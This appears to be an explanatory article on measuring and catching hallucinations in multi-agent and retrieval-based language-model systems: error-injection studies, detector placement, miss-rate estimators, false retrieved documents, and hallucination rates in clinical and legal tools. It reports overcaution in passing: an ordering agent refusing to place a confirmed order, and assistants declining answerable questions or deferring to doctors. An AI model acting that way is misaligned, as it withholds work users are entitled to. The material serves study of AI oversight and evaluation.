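The researchers used 140 questions from FinanceBench, a collection of questions about real company filings. They altered 346 numbers in the Researcher's output, two or three per question, before the Analyst received it. They shifted amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points.

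One of their examples shows how such an error changes form. The Researcher writes that Boeing's cost of sales was $71.2 billion, when it was $63.1 billion. Anyone with the filing can look that number up. The Analyst then calculates an 8.3% increase over the previous year. Checking this requires finding both years' figures and redoing the calculation, which would show that costs fell by about 4%. The Writer adds that Boeing "faced significant cost headwinds". If the text keeps this phrase but drops the number, a program that matches numbers has nothing to compare.

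Singh and Pawar first measured how often two detectors found the altered numbers at each stage. GPT-4o judged plausibility without seeing the filings, and a program compared the numbers in the text with a reference.

| Text checked | GPT-4o without the source | Number matcher |
|---|---:|---:|
| Researcher's figures | 72.0% | 91.9% |
| Analyst's calculations | 60.4% | 73.1% |
| Writer's draft | 53.2% | 65.0% |
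| Final report | 50.9% | 67.1% |

Most of the loss happened in the first two handoffs, where the figures became calculations and then prose. The Reviewer changed little, and the matcher did slightly better on the final report than on the draft.

A second experiment compared three arrangements. One had no checks, another ran a number matcher on the final report, and the third ran the same kind of matcher at each of the three handoffs and passed notes with corrections to the next agent.

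| Result | No check | End check | Check at each handoff |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Injected errors that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of injected errors | 26 of 140 | 28 of 140 | 96 of 140 |
| Consistency score, out of 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The handoff checks reduced the surviving errors from 210 to 56. The reports became less coherent, partly because in 87 of the 266 caught cases the next agent removed the wrong number without putting in the right one. The consistency score ignores accuracy, so a fluent report with a false figure can score higher than a correct report that leaves the figure out.

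### Does timing matter more than method?

Singh and Pawar's experiment does not support their conclusion that the timing of a check matters more than the tool, because the two arrangements differed in more than timing. The end check could flag errors but not correct or remove them, so the report went out unchanged. The survival rate was therefore bound to be close to that of no check at all, however many errors the matcher found.

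In the first experiment, the matcher found 67.1% of the injected errors in the final report. If the system had acted on this end check by deleting those errors, at most about 33% would have remained, compared with the reported 58.4%. That difference would account for about 25 of the 42 points between the end check and the handoff checks. The remaining 17 points may be a real advantage of earlier checks, but the estimate is rough because the experiments used different models and the matchers had different tolerances. A fair test would let the end check send the report back for correction with the same reference.

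That reference was also much better than one a live system would have. In the first experiment, the matcher compared the text with the benchmark's answers, its supporting evidence and the Researcher's output from before Singh and Pawar altered it. They describe the second experiment's matcher as the same kind of tool with a looser tolerance of 2%, and do not describe a different reference. No operator has a copy of the text from before the error, so a live check would have to find the right figure in the filings, and it would sometimes find the wrong one.

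The study also favoured the first handoff by inserting every error before it, so the first check covered all of them in their simplest form. In a real system, the Analyst can miscalculate and the Writer can exaggerate, and a check on the Researcher's figures cannot catch either mistake. The study tested only large changes to numbers.

Singh and Pawar also argue that 89.3% of errors escape by the last handoff because prose has made them nearly impossible to recover. This figure comes from the third check, which flagged 10.7% of all 346 injected errors. But the earlier checks had already removed most of those errors, leaving only 24.6% in the text. If the third check flagged only errors that were still there, it caught about 43% of them. The matcher's 65% on the Writer's draft in the first experiment also shows that most of these errors were still recoverable.

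### Three checks that missed the same errors

The paper predicts the survival rate by multiplying the miss rates of the three handoff checks:

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 0.106

This prediction assumes that the checks miss errors independently, which the study's own counts rule out. The first check caught 75.4% of the errors and missed 85. The other two caught only 5 of those 85, although the second check flagged more than half of all the errors. Together, the three checks caught 76.9% of the errors and missed 23.1%, more than twice the predicted share.

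By the formula for joint misses given earlier, the correlation between the misses of the first two checks is at least 0.52, and the highest value their miss rates allow is 0.59. A high correlation is expected because all three checks run the same matcher with the same reference. If the matcher fails to match "71,200" in a table in millions with "$71.2B" in the text, it will probably fail again at the next handoff. Most of the second check's flags were on errors that the first check had already flagged but that were still in the text.

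The checks missed 23.1% of the altered numbers, but only 16.2% survived to the end because some of the missed numbers dropped out of the reports anyway. The study appears to count an error as surviving only if the altered number is still in the text. It would not count a conclusion that rests on the number without repeating it, so 16.2% may understate the remaining damage.

### Where to place a check

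For a short answer that the system can hold back, the best place is usually the end, where the detector has the most evidence.

A chain of agents needs a check before any step that discards evidence. In the financial system, one good place is the first handoff, where the filings and the raw figures are both available. Alternatively, the system could keep the evidence by linking each number to its filing and storing the inputs to each calculation. A final check could then verify the numbers and calculations too. Singh and Pawar mention this design but did not test it, so nobody yet knows how much it would reduce the advantage of handoff checks. A final check is necessary in any case, because later agents can add errors.

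Correcting errors early in a long answer is worthwhile if later claims depend on earlier ones. It helps more in a biography that starts with the wrong person than in a list of unrelated facts. The inline detector must also have a low false alarm rate, because an unnecessary correction can introduce errors into the rest of the answer.

The timing of a check matters most before a step that the system cannot undo, such as sending an email, making a payment or displaying a dose to a patient. Singh and Pawar also include writes to an agent's long-term memory, because every later task that reads the memory can repeat the error. A check at these points needs to be able to stop the step, because a flag that is only logged would leave the user in the same position as the end check did in their experiment.

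## How can an operator estimate what a live system misses?

Most companies review the answers their detector flags, because they expect to find errors there. This review measures precision, but it can't measure sensitivity, because nobody checks the answers that passed for missed errors. An operator who compares the many errors caught with the few known misses will greatly overestimate the detector's sensitivity.

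Medical statisticians call this *partial verification bias*. *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) illustrates it with a heart scan given to 2,688 patients. Doctors checked the diagnosis with an invasive test in 427 of the 1,423 patients with a positive scan, but in only 44 of the 1,265 with a negative one. Of these 471 patients, 200 had heart disease, and the scan had caught 195 of them, for an apparent sensitivity of 97.5%. The other 5 were among the 44 patients with a negative scan. If the disease rates in the two tested groups hold for all patients with the same scan result, the scan missed about 144 patients with the disease and caught about 650, so its sensitivity is about 82%.

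That correction assumes that the doctors' choice of which negative patients to test was unrelated to who was ill. User complaints badly violate this assumption, because users report only the errors they notice.

### Correcting the flag rate

An operator who already knows a detector's sensitivity and specificity can estimate prevalence from the flag rate alone. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the method in 1978 for medical screening, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to model judges. The flag rate f is the sum of correct flags and false alarms:

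f = p·Se + (1 − p)(1 − Sp)

Solving for prevalence gives the Rogan-Gladen estimate:

p = (f + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

The share of all answers that are missed errors is then p(1 − Se). The table shows this share for two detectors on the same traffic, where 10% of answers are hallucinated.

| | Good detector | Poor detector |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 60% |
| Specificity | 95% | 60% |
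| Se + Sp − 1 | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Flag rate | 13.5% | 42% |
| Estimated prevalence | 10% | 10% |
| Estimate if assumed specificity is 2 points too low | 7.8% | 0% |
| Estimate if assumed specificity is 2 points too high | 12.1% | 18.2% |

With exact error rates, both detectors give the correct estimate. But an error of two percentage points in specificity can put the poor detector's estimate anywhere from 0% to 18%. Even two points is optimistic, because an operator who measures specificity on 200 correct answers knows it only to within about 3 points for the good detector and 7 for the poor one.

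The formula fails when Se + Sp equals 1, because its denominator is then zero. The detector flags wrong and correct answers equally often, so the flag rate is the same at any prevalence. Close to that point, the formula divides a small, uncertain number by another small number. Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, had this problem when checking whether titles recommended by four language models existed in a film catalogue. People had found only three invented titles to test the judge on, and three of the four corrected hallucination rates were negative.

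### Combining a few human labels with many automatic ones

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, estimates the error rate over all traffic without separate estimates of the detector's sensitivity and specificity. People label a random sample of the live traffic, and the operator subtracts the error rate they find from the detector's flag rate in the same sample. Subtracting this difference from the flag rate over all traffic gives the estimate.

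Suppose the good detector flags 13.5% of all answers. In a random sample of 500, it flags 66 (13.2%) and people find 48 errors (9.6%). The detector overstates the sample's error rate by 3.6 points, so the estimated error rate for all answers is 13.5% − 3.6%, or 9.9%.

A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much the automatic labels count:

p = h + λ(F − f)

Here h is the human error rate in the sample, f is the detector's flag rate in the sample and F is its flag rate over all traffic. A weight λ of 1 gives the original method, and 0 ignores the detector. The best weight is about 0.66 for the good detector and 0.07 for the poor one, so the poor detector has little effect on the estimate. By the variance formula in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026), 500 human labels combined with unlimited flags from the good detector give an estimate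 as precise as about 1,130 human labels alone would, compared with about 510 for the poor detector.

These figures are for prevalence, and the number of missed errors is harder to pin down. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive the most precise estimator for this design. For yes-or-no labels it amounts to taking the human error rate among flagged answers and among passed answers, and weighting each by its share of traffic. Suppose that 43 of the 66 flagged answers in the sample are wrong, and 5 of the 434 passed ones:

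13.5% × 43/66 + 86.5% × 5/434 = 8.8% + 1.0% = 9.8%

The second term is the share of answers that are missed errors. The estimate is based on only five errors, so its 95% interval runs from 0.3% to 2.3%. To narrow the interval, an operator would have to read more passed answers or use a score that separates doubtful passed answers from the rest. More automatic labels would not help, because every passed answer has the same label.

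### How the estimators compare

Chen and colleagues proved that PPI is more precise than Rogan-Gladen for any imperfect judge, given enough data and human labels that are a random sample of the same traffic. PPI++ with the best weight is more precise still. In simulations with 2,000 answers and a judge with 60% sensitivity and 60% specificity, Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++.

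They also tested the methods on people's preferences between pairs of chatbot answers, with human labels for 10% of the pairs. The 90% intervals for how often people preferred one model were 0.76 to 0.96 wide with Rogan-Gladen, nearly the whole range from 0 to 1, compared with 0.35 to 0.44 with PPI and 0.27 to 0.30 with PPI++. However, the 41 to 49 human labels alone would give an interval about 0.25 wide, so the judges seem to have added nothing. *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) reports a similar result on another set of human preferences, where PPI++ saved only about 3% of the labels.

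Shen and colleagues instead restrict the judge's error rates to a range that is plausible given the human labels. On toxic comments and unsafe model outputs, this lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods such as PPI++. Applying the restriction separately to answers the judge rated with higher and lower confidence lowered the error by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce. The restriction also introduces some bias, which can persist however much data the operator collects if the range is wrong. When failures are rare, most of the bias comes from a wrong false alarm rate.

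The choice between these methods matters less than the quality of the detector and the number of human labels. Rogan-Gladen is mainly useful when all the labelled data come from outside the live traffic, and then only if the detector's error rates are the same on the labelled data and the live traffic.

### The ordering agent whose gate caught almost nothing

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) compared automatic checks with human review on an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The agent searches the menu, fills a cart and places the order once the customer confirms. A model judge scores each conversation on intent, brand voice and personalisation, and can note a suspected bug. A separate gate decides whether the conversation passes.

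Human reviewers found nine recurring problems in a batch of 31 conversations, and the paper credits the gate with catching two of them (22%, with a 95% interval of 6% to 55%). In a batch of 100 conversations, reviewers confirmed 23 defects and the gate caught none (95% interval 0% to 14%). Based on the conversation numbering, the smaller batch appears to be part of the larger one, in which the gate passed every conversation, so the two catches may have come from the judge's log of low scores.

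The gate passed all 220 conversations in one set because it failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. It did not use the judge's scores. The judge noted a suspected bug in 125 of the conversations, and a keyword search found that 114 of these notes concerned the cart or the confirmation step. The judge had no category for either, and it filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice. Of the 30 recurring problems that reviewers found across the project, 15 were in areas for which the judge had no category.

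Zhang and colleagues conclude that the judge detected most of the defects but the system discarded its observations. The judge's notes only partly support this, because the paper does not compare each note with human labels. Two people independently read 80 of the 220 test conversations and found defects in 15 (19%) and 9 (11%) of them, while the judge wrote notes on 57% of all 220. Many of the notes could be false alarms, and a gate that acted on all of them would have stopped more than half of the conversations.

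The percentages do not carry over to hallucination detectors in general. Software generated the test conversations, with an emphasis on difficult scenarios such as complex dietary requests and cancelled orders. Some of the defects were hallucinations, such as invented prices and statistics, but many involved no false statement, such as an agent refusing to place an order after the customer had confirmed it. The counts in the two batches also measure different things, because one recurring problem can cause many defects. Even so, operators have to measure a detector's sensitivity at the point where the system acts.

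### What a flag rate of zero means

The Rogan-Gladen formula fails on the 100 conversations that the gate passed. With f = 0, the numerator is Sp − 1, which is zero or negative, so the estimated prevalence is at most zero, even though reviewers had confirmed 23 defects in those conversations.

Adjusting the formula cannot fix this. A gate that never flags anything reports zero whether every conversation is sound or every one is faulty. If the operator knew the gate's sensitivity, zero flags could put an upper limit on the share of faulty conversations. With a sensitivity of 20% per conversation, for example, no flags in 100 conversations would make a share above about 15% unlikely. But estimating the sensitivity requires conversations that people have labelled.

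Zhang and colleagues calculate that if a gate flags 10% of conversations, the true rate could be 29% to 56%. This is only an illustration, because they assumed the gate's specificity and used the share of recurring problems caught in place of the share of faulty turns caught.

### A sampling plan for passed output

An operator can estimate misses directly by having people read a random sample of what the detector passed. *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (Tang, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026) describes such a plan for software that searches health records for rare outcomes. Reviewers check every flagged case and a random sample of the unflagged ones. Each miss they find counts as N/m misses, where N is the number of unflagged cases and m is the number of those reviewed. An operator with too many flagged cases to review can sample them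 in the same way.

The review should be blind, with flagged and passed answers mixed together and the detector's verdict hidden. Reviewers also need evidence that doesn't come from the detector. In Ravikumar's first attempt, people compared each recommended title with possible matches chosen by the software under test. When the software failed to find the right catalogue entry, the reviewer didn't see it either, so the software's measured recall was exactly 100%. Ravikumar discarded those labels. Similarly, a reviewer who sees only the passages a retrieval system found will overlook errors caused by a bad search.

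Reading everything avoids these sampling questions but takes a lot of work when errors are rare. Experts read all 1,161 peer reviews for Lin and colleagues and found only 20 with errors that could be used to measure recall. The main audit in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* covered only flagged questions, so experts also reviewed some accepted claims blind. A later section gives the results.

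#### Reading more of the doubtful answers

If the detector gives a score, reviewers can read a larger share of the answers just below the threshold, where errors are probably more common. Each answer must then count in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. Suppose a system handles 100,000 answers a month and people review 900:

| Group | Answers | Reviewed | Errors found | Answers each review stands for | Estimated errors |
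|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 300 | 180 | 33 | 6,000 |
| Passed, doubtful score | 10,000 | 300 | 24 | 33 | 800 |
| Passed, clear score | 80,000 | 300 | 3 | 267 | 800 |

The detector caught about 6,000 of 7,600 errors, a sensitivity of 79%. Without the weights, it would seem to have caught 180 of 207, or 87%. Half of the estimated misses come from three errors in the last group. The 95% interval for that group alone is about 170 to 2,300 errors, so sensitivity could be between 66% and 86%.

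It is easy to oversample doubtful answers too heavily. In this example, dividing the 600 reviews of passed answers equally between doubtful and clear answers gives an estimate no more precise than choosing 600 passed answers at random. The best division is about 150 doubtful answers and 450 clear ones, which lowers the standard error by about 10%. Tang and colleagues suggest a small random pilot to find out whether oversampling is worthwhile. In their simulations, oversampling helped when misses were concentrated among high-risk cases and made little difference otherwise.

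The gain can be larger when errors are very rare and the score is good. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues sample content in proportion to its views and a risk score, which puts 6 to 11 times as many rule-breaking items in the sample as choosing by views alone. In a simulation, using the score this way narrowed the interval by about 46%. Raising the score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as the plain score did, because a few low-score items then had very large weights.

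Every answer that the detector passes must have some chance of being sampled, including those with the best scores. If the detector relies on uncertainty, sampling only doubtful answers would leave out most of the errors that the model repeats confidently.

#### How many answers to read

If reviewers find no errors in a random sample of n passed answers, the *rule of three* gives an upper limit of about 3/n on the error rate, with 95% confidence. If the true error rate is q, the chance of finding no errors is (1 − q)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when q is about 3/n. Finding no errors in 300 answers therefore means the rate is at most about 1%, which could still be 900 errors among 90,000 passed answers. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, reviewers would need to find no errors in about 3,000 answers.

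If errors turn up, the operator needs to read more answers to get a useful estimate. Measuring a 1% error rate to within half a percentage point takes about 1,500 answers.

Errors in the same answer are often related, so an operator who counts claims should sample whole answers and calculate the uncertainty from the variation between answers. The operator should also fix the sample size in advance because, as *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) points out, an ordinary confidence interval is not valid otherwise. A team that checks the result every day and stops when it looks good will report too low an error rate.

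Sometimes the operator only needs to know whether the error rate is below a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes a test that assumes the rate is at or above the limit unless there is enough evidence that it is lower. If the sample is too small to provide that evidence, the system does not pass.

### Errors in the human labels

All these estimates treat the human labels as correct. When two annotators read the same 80 ordering conversations, they agreed on 90% of them, mostly because sound conversations were common. One annotator marked 15 conversations as faulty and the other marked 9, but they had only 8 in common. In 7 of the 8 disagreements, one annotator had found a real defect that the other had missed.

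Reviewers who miss errors make a detector look better than it is, while reviewers who mark correct answers as wrong make it look worse. When the detector misses few errors, marking correct answers as wrong can have the larger effect. Suppose 1% of the answers a detector passes are wrong, and a reviewer catches 80% of them but also marks 1% of the correct answers as wrong. The measured error rate is then about 1.8%, almost double the true rate.

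A second expert can catch most of the first reader's false alarms by checking every answer marked as wrong, which takes little work because there are few such answers. To estimate how many errors the first reader overlooked, someone also has to reread a sample of the answers marked as correct. Two readers can still overlook the same error, and a later section covers the limits of human reviewers.

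### When the traffic or the model changes

Sensitivity and specificity measured on one model may not hold for another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but a Rogan-Gladen estimate that used the same judge error rates for both models wrongly put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. The judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers. Its sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. PPI++ with separate human labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at about 15 points.

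An operator who updates a model faces the same problem. In the earlier example of an update that removed mostly easy-to-spot errors, the detector's sensitivity dropped from 90% to 66%. If specificity were 95% and the operator kept using the old sensitivity, the Rogan-Gladen estimate would be about 2 missed errors per 1,000 claims, but the true number would be more than 9. The flag rate would also fall, so the dashboard would show an improvement in both figures.

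Fresh human labels from the new model's traffic would reveal the difference, as they would after a change in the detector, the document collection or the kinds of questions users ask. Dobi and colleagues send a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers to measure the labelling model's error rates on current content. When the measured rate jumps, they label the same items again and have experts check those with the most influence on the result before accepting the change as real. When they update the risk score, they also run the old and new versions side by side. Both should give about the same prevalence, because the score only affects which items enter the sample, and the weighting corrects for that.

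## How much does retrieval grounding reduce the errors that remain?

Giving a model documents that contain the answer can remove most of its errors. In one recent comparison, the share of wrong answers fell from about 55% to 2%. Retrieval helps much less if the collection lacks the answer or the search misses it, and false documents can make a model less accurate than it would be with no documents.

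### How retrieval works

Most retrieval grounding takes the form of *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG). The Zanzibar assistant in *MAM-AI*, a prototype that has had no trial in clinics, does it in four steps:

1. Software splits 87 clinical guideline documents into 63,650 passages.
2. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. When a nurse asks a question, the same model turns the question into a vector, and the system finds the three passages with the most similar vectors.
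4. The system adds these passages to the prompt, and a language model writes an answer with citations to the source pages.

Retrieval can reduce missed errors by making hallucinations less common, because the model no longer has to rely on memory, and by giving a detector something to compare the answer with. Missed errors per claim are p(1 − Se), where p is the share of claims that are hallucinated and Se is the detector's sensitivity, so the two effects multiply. For example, if retrieval cuts hallucinated claims from 10% to 3% and raises the detector's sensitivity from 50% to 70%, missed errors fall from 5% of claims to 0.9%.

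### The same model with and without documents

Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, put 1,000 short factual questions to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 three times, with and without retrieval. Without documents, it answered 29% correctly, declined 16% and got about 55% wrong. With OpenAI's file search, it answered 95% correctly, declined 3% and got 2% wrong.

The document collection was unusually good. The researchers gathered one web document for each question, and 982 of the 1,000 documents contained the answer. The researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, which sells one of the three retrieval products they tested, but they released their logs, and the company's product did not come first on their main score.

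For the other 18 questions, the answer was missing from the collection, so retrieval could not help. Google's product still answered in 53 of 54 attempts, OpenAI's in 12 and CustomGPT.ai's in 9. Some of these answers were correct because the model had learned the fact in training.

### Errors when the passage is found and when it is not

Let h be the hit rate, the share of questions for which the search finds the right passage. The share of answers that are wrong is then:

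h × (error rate when found) + (1 − h) × (error rate when not found)

The counts from Do Rosario and colleagues give an approximate example, if "found" means that the collection contains the answer. The last two columns of the table are calculated for a less complete collection that lacks 20% of the answers.

| Product | Wrong, answer in collection | Wrong, answer missing | Wrong overall, 20% missing | Same, if all answers from memory are wrong |
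|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenAI | 1.7% | 11% | 3.6% | 5.8% |
| Google | 2.4% | 37% | 9.3% | 21.5% |
| CustomGPT.ai | 2.2% | 6% | 2.9% | 5.1% |

The three products are almost equally accurate when the collection has the answer, but Google's makes about three times as many errors as the others when a fifth of the answers are missing. The final column is closer to the situation of a company with private documents, where the model's memory is unlikely to hold the right answer. The rates for missing answers are rough because they are based on only 18 questions.

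Better search does not always reduce wrong answers much. Do, Taleka and colleagues (2026), in *IRB*, generated 1,000 questions from sentences in Wikipedia and the sources they cite. When the search returned every relevant document, GPT-5 was wrong on 15.5% of questions and declined 1.8%. When it did not, GPT-5 was wrong on 18.1% and declined 26.5%. The reported scores imply a hit rate of about 76%, so the overall error rate was:

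0.76 × 15.5% + 0.24 × 18.1% = 16.1%

Perfect search would lower this only to 15.5%, even if the questions on which search now fails are no harder than the rest. It would mainly increase correct answers, from 76% to 83%, because the model would decline less often.

Many of the errors that remain after a successful search may come from false premises in the questions, such as a wrong date. A fifth of the questions contain one, and the model should point it out. GPT-5 did so for 24% of these questions without documents and 50.5% with them, but retrieval lowered GPT-4.1 mini's share from 10% to 1.5%.

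### Which failures can a detector still see?

Retrieval leaves several kinds of error, and a detector that compares the answer with the retrieved passages can catch only some of them.

| Failure | Can the comparison reveal it? |
|---|---|
| The source is false or outdated | No, because the answer matches the source |
| The search misses the passage and the model answers from memory | Yes, but correct answers from memory look unsupported too |
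| The model misreads the passage | Yes |
| The model adds a claim that the passage does not contain | Yes, but true additions also trigger flags |
| The answer leaves out something important | No, unless the detector also checks for completeness |

Suppose a third of the hallucinated claims in the first example repeat false statements from documents. The detector then catches none of these and 70% of the others, so missed errors rise from 0.9% to 1.6% of claims.

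### How much damage do false documents do?

In *RAGStress*, Yang, Ma and Du (2026) measured how often models follow a false source. They turned multiple-choice exam questions into short reference articles and had Claude 3 Haiku alter them. Five models then answered 700 questions under different conditions. The table shows the share of correct answers, with the results for false articles averaged over three levels of subtlety.

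| Model | No documents | Correct articles | Articles with a false answer | Mixed collection |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6% | 99.7% | 74.7% | 95.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.7% | 99.4% | 52.2% | 82.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.1% | 99.9% | 50.4% | 91.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.1% | 100.0% | 29.9% | 81.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.3% | 98.6% | 27.2% | 74.7% |

Every model did worse when given false articles than when given no documents. Qwen3-32B lost 53 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 4, although Qwen answered more questions correctly to begin with. Prior knowledge of the subject therefore did not stop false sources from causing errors.

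This is close to a worst case, because every retrieved article was false. In the mixed collection, about 79% of retrieved passages came from altered articles, but some of the alterations did not change the answer. Models did much better with this collection, and three of the five still scored higher than they did without documents. Articles with misprinted numbers did little harm, but the test scored only the letter the model chose, and a model might copy the wrong number into a written answer.

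In *When Context Misleads* (2026), Qwen2.5-14B answered 91.5% of one set of questions correctly from memory but 42.0% after reading misleading passages, and explicit instructions to seek the truth did not solve the problem. Checking the model's confidence may not help either. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 expressed more confidence but became less accurate as the share of misleading passages grew.

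Even reliable sources can disagree. The developer of the Zanzibar assistant traced 16 apparent errors to guidelines that contradict each other. For example, one World Health Organization document puts the start of active labour at 4 cm of dilation and another at 5 cm. Whichever figure the model gives, a checker can find a passage that contradicts it.

### When accurate documents make answers worse

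Retrieval can also make answers worse even when the documents contain nothing false. When the Zanzibar assistant's model answered 312 clinical cases written by nurses in Kenya without retrieval, it conveyed 33% of the key facts that experts expected. Adding retrieval lowered this to 28%. About 16% of answers were potentially harmful, with or without retrieval.

The benefit of retrieval grounding depends partly on the search, because the model closely follows whatever the search returns. When asked about a pregnant patient with "severe nausea", an assistant found a passage on treatment and named several drugs. When the question used the medical term, "hyperemesis gravidarum", the three passages returned included a definition and a student exercise, and the assistant recommended only "an antiemetic", even though the collection still contained the right passage. In a broader test, the search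 found a complete and specific passage for about 70% of queries.

Strict instructions to use only the documents can have a similar effect. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) found that a model was about six percentage points more accurate without documents than with accurate retrieved passages. The model could name the San Francisco 49ers as a team Colin Kaepernick played for, but it replied that it lacked information when the passages did not mention this. Given passages that were true but off-topic, it declined to answer all 147 times, which meant fewer useful answers but no additional false ones.

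A model that copies too readily from retrieved text can add false claims. *When Retrieval Hurts* (2026) tested a system that writes chest X-ray reports using three existing reports as a guide. Relevant reports raised a clinical accuracy score from 0.20 to 0.40, but the model also copied findings that did not apply to the new image. The rate of hallucinations that matched the retrieved reports was 0.76, compared with 0.18 expected from chance overlap. With mismatched reports, the accuracy score fell to 0.04.

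### How often does a model go beyond the right passage?

In the main test of the Zanzibar assistant's faithfulness, the developer removed search errors by supplying passages already rated as highly relevant for 2,989 questions. The answers then went through the two-stage audit described earlier, with Lynx as the detector and GPT-5 as the second check. With the assistant's current instructions, GPT-5 found 44 answers that contradicted the passages and 55 that added unsupported claims, or 3.3% in total. Most of the other flags were for omissions or refusals.

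The instructions affected the kind of error. Under an earlier version, the system often told the nurse to see a doctor instead of giving advice. The new version reduced such replies, but the number of answers with unsupported additions rose from 28 to 55.

The 3.3% excludes errors that Lynx missed. GPT-5 also judged a sample of 50 answers that Lynx had passed, to estimate how many errors it missed. The result implies that 23% of all answers had a contradicted or unsupported claim, and that Lynx would have caught only about one in seven of those answers.

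*MAM-AI* rejects the 23% figure because GPT-5 counted sound medical detail as unsupported if it was missing from the three passages, which penalises long answers. A larger model that wrote longer answers had a rate of 1.0% by Lynx and 96% by GPT-5. This penalty is a good reason to doubt that 23% of answers are medically wrong. But it does not show that Lynx missed few errors, so 3.3% is best treated as a minimum for answers that depart from their passages. Clinicians have not reviewed the answers, so the share that is medically wrong is unknown.

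### The hospital tool with a 12% hallucination rate

A much higher figure comes from a 2026 preprint in which Bodanki, Capone and colleagues evaluated Epic IP Insights, a tool that summarises patient records and is built into the record system of seven hospitals. According to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), an automatic detector split 671 summaries into 40,452 claims and flagged 11.79% of them.

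The headline figure is the share of claims, not of summaries or uses, that the detector flagged. An average summary had about 60 claims, of which the detector flagged about 7. The true error rate may differ. The researchers compared the detector with doctors' judgements on only five summaries, where the two agreed on 96.95% of 295 claims. If that agreement held for all the summaries, the true rate would be between about 8.7% and 14.8%, depending on whether the disagreements were false alarms or misses. Five summaries are too few to be confident that it did.

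The tool used an average of only 5.8% of each patient's available notes, which Yesil Science describes as ignoring the patient's history. The tool had ample opportunity to leave out important facts, but this percentage doesn't measure how often it did, because many notes in a long record may repeat each other or have little bearing on the current problem.

Some errors would probably reach a decision unchecked. Of the clinicians surveyed, 45.9% were comfortable relying on the tool's output with little verification.

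### Legal research tools

In a preregistered test by Magesh and colleagues, published in 2025, commercial legal research tools with retrieval hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, according to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026). Companies had sold some of the first such tools as free of hallucinations. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) gives GPT-4's hallucination rate as 43%, so the tools' rates were about a quarter to three fifths lower. This compares different products, not one model with and without retrieval, and the products have since changed.

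Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested newer models in systems built for research. They combined four models with two search methods and asked 149 questions about the EU's data protection law and 168 about a national civil code. The table shows the share of answers with at least one claim that the evidence did not support.

| Model and search method | Data protection law | Civil code |
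|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5, keyword search | 20.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5, vector search | 36.2% | 22.0% |
| GPT-4, keyword search | 30.9% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4, vector search | 20.1% | 9.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, keyword search | 29.5% | 45.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, vector search | 48.3% | 32.1% |

Neither search method was best for every model, so an operator has to test the particular combination of model and search method. Error rates are much lower when counted by claim than by answer. For GPT-5 with keyword search, only 1.5% of claims about data protection law were unsupported, but the average answer had 18 claims. The checker's false alarms could account for much of that 1.5%.

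Das and colleagues also report how many claims the evidence contradicted, which would be the more serious errors. This breakdown is unreliable because, for several systems, the rate of contradicted claims is higher than the rate of all unsupported claims, which is supposed to include them.

Neither study shows how many errors lawyers catch before filing. *Commit or Abstain?* cites a public tracker with 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. In October 2026, a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking statements from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. These cases show that errors still reach courts, but not how often, because nobody knows how many filings used AI.

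### Is missing information the larger problem?

Roberts, Bedrick and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor*, argue that medical tools will eventually be limited by what they leave out. A doctor who doubts a statement in a summary can follow its link to the original note. But if the summary omits a drug allergy, it has no link that would lead the doctor to it. The doctor can only be sure of catching omissions by reading the whole record, which the tool was meant to make unnecessary. They also expect language models to improve faster than search, so that omissions caused by search will make up a growing share of errors.

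Some evidence suggests that omissions are already more common than inventions. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites Asgari and colleagues' review of 12,999 sentences from AI-written clinical notes, which found a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%. TechTarget reports that in a ten-week pilot at Stanford, 11 hospital doctors reviewed summaries that a system using Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted overnight. According to epocrates, missing information was the most common problem (25%), followed by factual mistakes (20%) and made-up content (2%).

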